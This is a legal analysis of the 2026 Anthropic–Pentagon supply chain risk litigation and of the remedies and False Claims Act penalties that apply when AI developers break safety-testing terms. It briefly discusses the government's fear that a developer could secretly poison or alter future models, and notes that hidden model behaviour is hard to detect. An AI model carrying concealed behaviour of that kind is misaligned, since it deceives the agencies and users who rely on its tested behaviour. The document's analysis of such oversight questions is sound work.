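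Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

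Soon afterwards, GSA removed Claude from its AI platform, the Treasury stopped using it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

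Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had signed a memo two days earlier describing Anthropic as a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which courts review separately. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

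| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" a system |
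| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic won the first round in San Francisco. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that protects one side until the court decides the case. It blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes Lin rejecting the "Orwellian notion" behind designating an American company. But she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch lawfully to other suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency pause of the injunction.

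Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other designation while the case continued, but three judges refused on 8 April. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and agreed to hear the case quickly. But they weighed that harm against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them describing Anthropic's likely loss as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm".

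The April order did not settle whether the designation was legal. The judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In the meantime, the order left the designation under section 4713 in effect, and the San Francisco injunction did not cover it. The Pentagon had already ended its contracts with Anthropic and forbidden other contractors to use the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work.

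### Lin's August decision

In a 59-page decision on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what section 3252 allows.

For its speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin found direct evidence in the officials' words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael, in his memo, had attributed the increased risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

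The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin did not accept this, because the limits had been in place for two years and nothing in the record showed that officials had raised a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. The government had also told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

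Lin also distinguished between the government making decisions as a customer and using its sovereign power to punish a company. Courts give the government more freedom when it ends a contract or declines to award one. But here the government had barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to cut ties with Anthropic. Lin added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test that applies to contracting decisions.

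The Pentagon made a basic technical mistake when Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it could not do this, and the government offered none in reply. A deployed model did not change, and the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new model before using it. Anthropic could have explained this before the designation if the government had given it notice and a chance to respond.

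The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliberately "poison" future versions of Claude during training. At a hearing in July, its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware (Huamani 2026, *Judge*). Hidden behaviour is hard to find reliably in any developer's models, not just Anthropic's. Lin noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it had time to hear from Anthropic first.

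Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared that no less drastic measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with the company.

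The government's other dealings with Anthropic also undermined its case. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Press reports at the time said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. Lin saw no sign in these dealings that the government genuinely feared Anthropic was a saboteur.

Anthropic lost one claim against all the defendants. It argued that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products, but it had not shown clearly enough that he lacked the authority. Some agencies also won on narrower grounds, because they had made no final decision or had not carried out Trump's order.

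The blacklist remained in place after the ruling. A top Pentagon official reaffirmed it on 3 September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick, according to Curi (2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Pentagon could do this because Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation.

### The D.C. Circuit's September decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252 but considered section 4713 broader.

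The majority's decision depended on two verbs in section 4713, under which a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

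Anthropic argued that it could not access a model once it was deployed. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow study of every way the Pentagon's contractors used Claude.

The judges excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's response and refused to reverse its decision in June. Since Anthropic had already tried and failed to persuade Hegseth, the judges thought an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

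The D.C. Circuit also disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's views on AI safety. This may be the most worrying part of the decision for developers who want usage limits, because even a company that keeps its criticism to itself has to refuse a demand to remove a limit if it wants to keep it.

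Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should refer to deliberate, deceptive subversion, like the terms that appear alongside it in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat too.

Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about supply chain attacks. Every software company controls how its product works, and most licences forbid some uses. If declining to permit a use counts as "denying" a function, an ordinary licence could meet the definition. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713 but "an adversary" in section 3252, which suggests it wanted to cover more than hostile actors. A commander who loses an essential tool also suffers the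 same harm whether the supplier acted from malice or principle.

CCIA warned that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that an American company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably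 agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

Unless the full court changes the result, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them. The section 3252 designation and the broader ban on dealing with Anthropic no longer apply, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal.

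### What the courts left open

Neither court decided whether the Pentagon had to respect Anthropic's two limits while the contracts lasted. Anthropic did not claim that the Pentagon had broken them, so the judges had no reason to rule on the consequences of a breach. They also did not decide whether either forbidden use would be legal.

Both decisions also leave the Pentagon free to buy from other companies. Lin said nobody disputed this, and she allowed the government to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She struck down a punishment that went much further than ending a contract, and she relied heavily on insults that officials published. A more careful administration could drop a developer over its usage limits and leave far less evidence of retaliation.

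Anthropic's limits held in the sense that the company never had to supply Claude for the two uses, and the Pentagon did not carry out its threat to compel it. But the limits did not stop the Pentagon from getting broader terms from OpenAI. A usage limit can restrict what a customer does with one company's model, but the customer can still switch to another company's.

### The national security memorandum of June 2026

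In June 2026, while both cases were pending, the administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs agencies to end contracts with any firm that repeatedly limits how the government uses its products.

This policy is easier to defend in court than Trump's February order. An agency that ends a contract does not have to call the company an adversary or tell other businesses to avoid it. A developer could still sue if it had evidence that the agency was punishing it for its speech, but a standing policy that applied to every supplier would make retaliation harder to prove.

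Like Hegseth's January order, the memorandum binds officials and does not change existing contracts. But a developer that insists on its limits more than once now risks losing its current business, even if its contract clearly gives it the right to insist.

A president could use the same method to support safety by instructing agencies to end contracts with developers that repeatedly skip promised tests or hide serious incidents. Those developers could lose a great deal of money. But Anthropic was willing to risk billions of dollars to keep two contract terms, and within weeks the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's next model. A developer whose model the government badly wanted could resist a testing requirement in the same way.

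## What the government can do when a contractor breaks a safety term

When a developer breaks a promise in a contract, the government's ordinary remedies range from withholding a payment to barring the company from federal work. The supply chain designation that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, by contrast, did not require a breach. Agencies must buy commercial products when these meet their needs, so many AI purchases follow the commercial rules in Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The government is rewriting the FAR. Virtually all agencies have adopted the new model text, although the formal rules were still proposals in September 2026, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

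### Remedies for a breach

| Remedy | Who decides | What the government must show | How the contractor can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing payment or cutting the price | Contracting officer | The product or service does not meet the contract | Claim to the contracting officer, then appeal |
| Notice with time to fix the problem | Contracting officer | The contractor has not met a term | Written reply |
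| Poor performance rating | Agency officials who oversee the contract | Facts that support the rating | Comments, review by a senior official, then a claim |
| Termination for default | Contracting officer | A failure that the contractor has not fixed and cannot excuse | Appeal |
| Damages | Contracting officer at first | A breach, a loss and a link between them | Appeal |
| Suspension | Suspending and debarring official | Adequate evidence of serious misconduct and an immediate need to act | Written objections, then a lawsuit |
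| Debarment | Suspending and debarring official | Misconduct that is more likely than not | Written objections, then a lawsuit |

A contractor can appeal a contracting officer's final decision to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The government can usually act before it has to defend its decision, which gives it an advantage over a developer trying to enforce a usage limit.

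The standard commercial terms, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026), allow the government to test what a contractor delivers. If the product falls short, the government can demand a free repair or replacement, or seek a lower price if neither would solve the problem. Once it has accepted a product, it must use these remedies within a reasonable time and before the product's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. These limits suit physical goods such as trucks better than AI models, because a developer that replaces its model every month could argue that an agency complaining in July about the May version is too late.

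Withholding payment also works only while the agency owes the developer a meaningful amount. An agency that pays $1 a year for a chatbot cannot put much pressure on the developer this way. Under GSA's clause, the agency could instead suspend use of the model without ending the contract.

**Notice to cure.** The contracting officer must send a cure notice before ending a commercial contract for any breach other than late delivery. The notice describes the breach and gives the contractor a chance to fix it. The standard terms do not set a minimum period for doing so.

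An agency can give the contractor a bad performance rating in a database that other agencies use. Under the rewritten Part 12, published in *FAR Overhaul*, past performance "should be an important evaluation factor" when agencies choose a commercial supplier. In *Todd Construction v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit held that contractors can challenge unfair ratings in the Court of Federal Claims. A bad rating would hurt a reseller with many competitors more than a developer whose model an agency particularly wants.

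The government can **terminate the contract for default**, which the FAR calls "termination for cause" in commercial purchases. The grounds include failing to comply with any term, or failing to give "adequate assurances of future performance" when the government asks for them. Under that wording, one skipped test could be enough, but courts treat termination for default as a drastic step. In *Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987), the Federal Circuit put the burden of justifying it on the government.

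A contractor is also excused if something beyond its control, and not its fault, prevented it from performing. If a developer promised to test its model in a classified government laboratory and the laboratory closed for a month, the government could not fairly blame the developer for missing the test. If a judge finds that a termination for default was improper, the law treats it as a termination for convenience, and the government must pay the contractor on that basis.

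**Damages.** Under the older text still in the published FAR, *12.403 Termination* (2026), the government's preferred remedy after a default is to buy a similar product elsewhere and charge the contractor for the extra cost. The new model text omits this preference but keeps the contractor liable for all remedies the law provides. An agency that pays $12 million to replace a $10 million service can claim $2 million, but it has no extra cost to claim if a rival's model costs the same or less.

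The standard terms also protect contractors from some of the largest claims. Unless a contractor has given an express warranty, it is not liable for consequential damages (knock-on losses) from defects in products the government has accepted. If hackers exploited a flaw in an accepted model and stole an agency's records, the developer could argue that the cost of dealing with the theft was a consequential loss.

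**Suspension and debarment** bar a company from new contracts across the executive branch. A suspension is temporary, usually during an investigation, while a debarment generally lasts up to three years. Grounds for debarment include fraud, a wilful failure to perform and a history of poor performance. Missing one test would rarely be enough, but lying about it might be, and could also bring fraud penalties. Both are meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, so a developer could argue against them by saying it had replaced the managers responsible and fixed its testing process. An agency head can also make an exception for a compelling reason, such as needing a model that no one else supplies.

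### Ending a contract without a breach

The government can also end a contract it no longer wants through a termination for convenience, which doesn't require the contracting officer to prove a breach or give the contractor time to fix anything. Under the standard commercial terms, the contractor receives a share of the price based on the work it has done, plus reasonable costs resulting from the termination. If an agency ended a one-year, $12 million contract after four months of steady service, it would owe about $4 million plus those costs. The contractor could challenge the decision by showing bad faith, but courts presume that officials act in good faith.

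This is often the easiest way to stop buying from a developer that ignores a safety term, because it avoids a long argument about whether the breach was serious or the test was adequate. But the developer keeps its payment, does not cover the cost of a replacement and has no default on its record. Will reports that under GSA's clause, a contractor owes decommissioning costs only after a termination for cause, so the agency could not recover those either.

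Contracts outside the commercial rules follow a more detailed settlement process. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) describes a plan to cut those contractors' deadline for submitting settlement proposals from a year to 90 days, without changing the information they must provide.

### How an agency can lose a safety term

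An agency that knows about a breach and does nothing may lose some of its rights. In *DeVito v. United States* (1969), a contractor missed a delivery date, and the government let it keep working for weeks before terminating the contract for default. The Court of Claims held that the government had waived the deadline. In general, a contractor can argue waiver if the government waits longer than is reasonable and the contractor relies on the delay by continuing to perform. After a waiver, the government can usually set a new, enforceable deadline if it is reasonable.

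An agency that repeatedly accepts work that breaks a term can lose the right to enforce that term for the rest of the contract. In *Gresham & Company v. United States* (1972), the government had repeatedly accepted dishwashers without the automatic detergent dispensers that its specifications required. When it later insisted on the dispensers, the Court of Claims held that it had given up the requirement for that contract. A developer could make the same argument if an agency knowingly accepted five untested updates and then objected to the sixth. The agency would have a good reply if the only official who knew was a technical manager, because waiver normally requires the knowledge and consent of someone with contracting authority.

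To avoid this without terminating the contract, a contracting officer can write to the developer after the first missed test to say that the agency still expects all later tests to be done.

The parties can also remove or weaken a term by written agreement, sometimes very quickly. OpenAI's chief executive announced the March change to the company's Pentagon contract on social media (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). That change added a restriction, but two parties that both wanted less testing could agree to reduce it just as quickly and with less publicity.

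### Remedies under other transaction agreements

The standard remedies do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's July 2025 awards. Tillipman explains that the Contract Disputes Act, which establishes the normal claims process, does not cover these agreements. The parties can choose to copy that process into their agreement.

If an agreement requires testing but sets no consequence for a missed test, the Pentagon cannot rely on the FAR's standard cure notice or default clause. It might still have an ordinary claim for breach, but the parties could first spend months arguing about where to bring it. However, the parties are free to agree on a remedy that suits AI better than the standard ones, such as letting the Pentagon keep using the previous version of a model, at no extra cost, until the developer has tested the new one.

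### What would happen after a skipped test

Suppose an agency pays a developer $12 million for a year's use of a model under a commercial contract. The developer promises to test every update for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, before delivering it. In June, under pressure from a rival's launch, the developer delivers an untested update.

If the contract requires a test report with each update, the agency will notice if one is missing and can refuse the update. Without that requirement, it may never find out about a breach. Under the rewritten Part 12, agencies generally rely on commercial suppliers to do their own testing. They also generally may not require a software company to provide technical information that it does not customarily give the public. An agency that wants to inspect test records therefore has to negotiate an audit right.

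GSA's clause would not reliably reveal the missed test either. The 72-hour reporting duty covers only violations of the clause, and the testing promise is a separate contract term. The seven-day notice might not help, since the developer could truthfully say it does not know whether the update weakened any safeguards. The agency could run its own tests to see how the model behaves, but these would not show what the developer did before delivery.

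Congress's auditors have stronger access. For most larger commercial contracts, the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, can examine records directly related to the contract until three years after the final payment. The developer does not have to create records that it would not normally keep. An auditor would discover that the June test results were missing only by asking for them.

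The government might be most likely to learn of a broken safety term from an employee of the developer. Federal law protects contractors' employees from retaliation if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to the government, including violations of law related to a contract and specific dangers to public safety. Whether the law would protect an employee who reported one missed test could depend on how dangerous the model might be.

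Once the agency knows, it would probably first send a cure notice. The developer could run the test in July and argue that it had fixed the problem. The test would give the agency the missing information, but people would already have used an untested model for weeks. A late test would be a poor substitute if the agency had wanted it mainly as a condition of release.

The agency would then have to show what it had lost:

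- If the model passes the late test, the agency has lost very little. It might recover the cost of hiring an outside evaluator. If that cost $200,000, the claim would be less than 2% of the contract price.
- If the model fails, the agency can stop using it and seek a lower price for the period in which it was unsafe. But the agency would struggle to put a value on a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.
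- If someone has already used the model to cause harm, the agency would have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on the result. The victims might also be people with no connection to the agency, whose losses it could not claim as its own.

Damages are therefore a weak deterrent in the cases where a test matters most. The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a sum the contractor owes for each missed test, which courts generally enforce if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. They could also make part of the price payable only when the agency receives the report.

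### Why the agency might do nothing

The agency may need the model too much to stop using it. Tillipman told Axios, "They need the AI companies." She also cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. An administration willing to do that would be unlikely to stop using the same model over a missed test.

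Many agencies also lack the staff to check. The government awarded about $755 billion in contracts in fiscal year 2024. Yet Tillipman and Schooner write that its acquisition workforce, the officials who award and manage these contracts, is smaller, more junior and in many respects less experienced than a generation ago. Congress began ordering cuts in 1989 and eventually shrank the defence part of that workforce by about half.

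Tillipman argues in *Governance as a "Blocker"* that retirements, buyouts and layoffs have since made the problem worse. Her main concern is the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which made it easier to waive testing and other oversight. Officials need time and experience to judge which checks they can safely drop, and the Pentagon was losing experienced people just as it gave the remaining staff more of these decisions to make. The strategy also made "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI but gave contracting officers no method for assessing it.

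More contracting officers would help with simple duties, such as noticing that a report is late, but the government would still need outside specialists to judge whether a test for biological weapons risks was any good.

Secrecy makes inaction easier. On a classified network, few people know how an agency uses a model, and those who do usually cannot discuss it. The developer may also have marked its test results as confidential business information. If the agency ignores a missed test, journalists and members of Congress may not find out. An official who had pushed for the update would have a personal reason to keep the missed test secret.

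### Why outsiders usually cannot sue

If the agency does nothing, the people the safety term was meant to protect generally cannot enforce it themselves. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the drug-pricing case, the Supreme Court held that even the hospitals and clinics named in the price agreements could not enforce them.

The Court was unanimous, with one justice not taking part. Congress had made the health department responsible for enforcing the price limits and had not given the facilities a right to sue. A lawsuit over the agreements would have bypassed that choice. The justices also worried that thousands of facilities could bring conflicting cases. They knew the department had enforced the limits poorly. Its inspector general had estimated that facilities overpaid by $3.9 million in June 2005 alone. But the Court noted that Congress had responded by strengthening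 the department's powers, not by allowing the facilities to sue.

A promise to test an AI model is different because it may go beyond anything in a statute. If it does, a court could not dismiss an outsider's lawsuit as an indirect attempt to enforce the statute. But the outsider would still have to show that the agency and the developer intended to give outsiders enforceable rights.

The Court left open whether an agency can expressly authorise outsiders to sue. A contract could, for example, name a state that uses the same model and allow it to demand the missing test. Developers would probably resist, since they could face several plaintiffs who disagree about what counts as an adequate test. An agency might object too, because it would lose the ability to settle the matter quietly.

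### The campaign against Grok

Outsiders can still ask the government to use its own powers. In August 2025 more than 30 groups wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, asking him to keep xAI's chatbot, Grok, out of federal agencies. The consumer group Public Citizen and the civil rights group Color of Change organised the letter. The groups said that Grok was biased, had produced hate speech and lacked safety testing. Axios (2025) noted that most of the groups opposed many of Trump's policies but were relying on his order against "woke AI".

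They also relied on OMB's memos. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* argued that M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot properly reduce its risks, and that M-25-22 requires them to buy AI they can use in line with that rule. GSA nevertheless made Grok available to every federal agency for 42 cents per agency. The groups wrote again on 29 October. According to Public Citizen (2025), Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the order and both memos.

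In February 2026, after Grok had produced nonconsensual sexualised images of women and apparent minors, the groups sent a third letter asking OMB to suspend Grok across the government (Public Citizen, *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*). One campaigner argued on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, that the administration's own policies clearly ruled out continued use.

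The legal argument was weaker than that suggests. The strictest duties in M-25-21 do not cover routine office uses of Grok. OMB memos also do not generally give outsiders a right to sue, and xAI does not breach its contract when an agency ignores one.

The campaign had not succeeded by February 2026. Agencies could still use Grok, and the groups said that OMB had not replied to either of their first two letters, according to the news site Decrypt. In May 2026, the Pentagon's classified-network agreements included one with SpaceX, xAI's parent company.

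## Penalties for false statements about safety

A developer that skips a promised test may owe the government very little, but it could owe far more if it told the government it had run the test. It might then have broken the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. Congress passed the Act in 1863, after contractors billed the Union for worthless goods during the Civil War. Settlements and judgments under it totalled $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

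### What counts as a false claim

The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *False claims*, covers anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment or causes someone else to present one. The government generally has to prove four things:

1. Someone asked for government money.
2. The request, or a statement supporting it, was false or misleading.
3. The company knew this, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly ignored the risk.
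4. The falsehood was material, meaning that it could have affected the government's decision to pay.

A claim can be any request for money, "whether under a contract or otherwise", including a bill under an other transaction agreement. But if the government pays a developer nothing, as under the Accord or a typical testing agreement, there is normally no claim. A developer that lied to CAISI about its test results could still face prosecution under a separate law that makes it a crime to deliberately mislead a federal agency about something material. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. Only the government can bring such a case, and it must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt.

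The words "causes someone else" matter when an agency buys a model through a reseller. Suppose an AI laboratory gives a reseller a false test report, and the reseller passes it on in good faith and bills the Department of Agriculture. The laboratory has no contract with the department, but it may be liable for causing the false claim. The Act can therefore apply to the company that trained the model even when GSA's clause does not.

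### Broken promises and false certificates

A developer that promises to test every update before delivery, then skips the test for its June update, has broken its promise. It has not lied unless it also states that it tested the June update before delivery, or makes a similar claim.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on this distinction in April 2026. Detroit had received federal transport money after agreeing to comply with federal requirements. The people suing alleged that the city's transport service for disabled passengers used a 40-minute pickup window in its performance reports, when the rules required 30 minutes. According to Gibson Dunn, the court held that the city had only promised future compliance, and that such a promise could not support a claim of false certification. The city's certificates did not use present-tense wording until 2019, too late to affect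 the case.

A promise can be fraudulent if the company never intended to keep it. Several appeals courts accept this theory under the Act, although the Sixth Circuit has never endorsed it. Fraudulent intent would be hard to prove against a developer that ran its tests for months and then skipped one before a rushed launch.

A company can also mislead the government by leaving something out. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a 17-year-old covered by the public insurance programme Medicaid, died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents learned that only one of the five people who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular kinds of therapy, and its staff had registered under job titles they were not qualified for.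 The Court held that such bills could be "half-truths", because anyone reading them would assume the clinic met basic staffing rules.

Under this theory, a bill has to make specific claims about the goods or services. An invoice for "June release, tested version" makes such a claim, which would be false if the developer had not tested the release. An invoice for "monthly access" might not, and the Court left open whether every bill implies that the company has met its legal duties. An agency that wants to rely on the Act therefore has good reason to ask for a signed certificate with each update.

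### What the company knew

Many AI safety terms are vague, so a developer accused of lying might say that it had interpreted "adequate testing" reasonably. The Supreme Court limited this defence in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Two pharmacy chains had reported their full retail prices to public insurers as their "usual and customary" prices, despite offering discounts to many customers. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it as they did. The Court held unanimously that whether the pharmacies had knowingly submitted false claims depended on what they believed when they submitted them.

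If an executive certified a developer's safety tests as adequate after reading a message from the safety team that called them inadequate, the message would be strong evidence that the certification was knowingly false. A failed attempt to get the testing rule changed would also be strong evidence. In 2026 the Fourth Circuit revived a case against a drug manufacturer that had asked a health agency to reword a pricing rule, failed, and allegedly kept reporting prices as though the agency had agreed. A developer that asked to skip a test, was refused, skipped it anyway and then certified that it had complied would be in a similar position.

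An honest mistake is not fraud, so the law protects a developer whose careful test missed a dangerous ability. This protection matters because nobody can yet guarantee that a test will find every such ability. But because liability depends on what the developer believed, employees might avoid putting their doubts in writing, which would make safety work worse. The Act reduces the incentive to avoid written doubts a little by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

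### Whether the government cared

In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court called the test for materiality "demanding" and said the False Claims Act was not meant for punishing ordinary breaches of contract. The Court rejected the government's argument that any violation was material if it would have entitled the government to withhold payment. The government's lawyers had accepted that, under this view, a health contractor could commit fraud by using foreign staplers when its contract required American ones. By contrast, the Court wrote that a company selling guns to the government should know that the guns must fire, even if the contract does not say so.

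When a contract term is neither clearly trivial nor clearly essential, courts look at how the government responds to violations. If the government consistently refuses to pay contractors who break the term, that is evidence that the term is material, but paying a claim in full despite knowing about the violation is "very strong evidence" that it is not.

This is a problem for AI safety terms, because agencies have no public record of refusing to pay developers over missed tests. It also means that if an agency learns in July that a developer skipped the June test and still pays the July bill as usual, it may weaken a later fraud case as well as its rights under the contract.

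### What a false testing certificate could cost

Suppose a developer falsely certifies that it has tested a model for dangerous capabilities, and an agency relies on the certificate and pays $2 million a month for a year. The False Claims Act requires the developer to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. But the loss could be anything from a small part of the $24 million to all of it.

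| | Government recovers the full price | Model was worth 10% less than the price |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $24 million | $2.4 million |
| Three times the loss | $72 million | $7.2 million |
| Penalties for 12 monthly bills | $171,696 to $343,428 | $171,696 to $343,428 |

The government would argue for damages based on everything it paid, saying that it would never have bought the model had it known the model was untested. The developer would reply that the agency had used a working model all year. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a contractor had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without disclosing conflicts of interest. The D.C. Circuit threw out damages based on everything the agency had paid, because the trial judge's instructions had effectively made the jury treat the advice as worthless. The Fifth Circuit allowed full recovery in *United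 States ex rel. Longhi v. Lithium Power Technologies* (2009), but that company had lied to win research grants, and the government had received nothing tangible.

An agency whose staff used the model every day would probably be closer to the second column. It would still need evidence for the 10%, such as the lower price of a similar model without the testing. The developer would owe the penalties even if a later test found nothing wrong, because they do not depend on any loss.

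Each penalty is between $14,308 and $28,619 under the Justice Department's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustments for 2025* (2025). These amounts still apply because the White House cancelled the 2026 increase after a lapse in government funding left it without the inflation figure for October 2025, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The number of penalties depends on how often the developer bills, so the same false certificate would bring only one penalty if the developer sent a single annual invoice. On a $1 contract, tripling the loss would yield at most $3, and although the penalty would be thousands of times the contract price, a leading AI developer could easily afford both.

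The Act also lets a court reduce the damages from three times the loss to two if a developer reports its own violation. The developer must cooperate fully and give investigators everything it knows within 30 days of discovering the violation, before it learns of any investigation. In the example, the reduction would save the developer $24 million or $2.4 million.

### How cybersecurity rules came to carry these penalties

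The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules are the best precedent for using the Act to enforce technical safety terms. They developed in four steps:

1. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for contractors' computer systems that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements, such as limiting who can log in.
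2. The Pentagon wrote the standard into its contracts through a clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply.
3. In late 2020 it began requiring contractors to score themselves against the standard and submit the result. Scores range from -203 to 110.
4. In November 2025 it began phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Depending on the information they handle, contractors assess themselves or undergo an outside assessment, and a senior official must affirm every year that the company still complies.

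The Justice Department acted before the last step. It announced in October 2021 that it would use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity, and settlements began in 2022. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) describes a "growing line" of settlements based on the Pentagon's clause and the NIST standard. The table also includes some based on other security requirements.

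| Year | Company | What the government or a whistleblower alleged | How the case began | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Aerojet Rocketdyne | Misrepresented its security to the Pentagon and NASA | Lawsuit by its former head of cybersecurity | $9 million |
| 2024 | Guidehouse and Nan McKay | Skipped required security testing of a website for rent aid | Lawsuit by a former employee's company | $11.3 million |
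| 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | Failed to meet security requirements in defence work | Lawsuit by a former director of engineering | $8.4 million |
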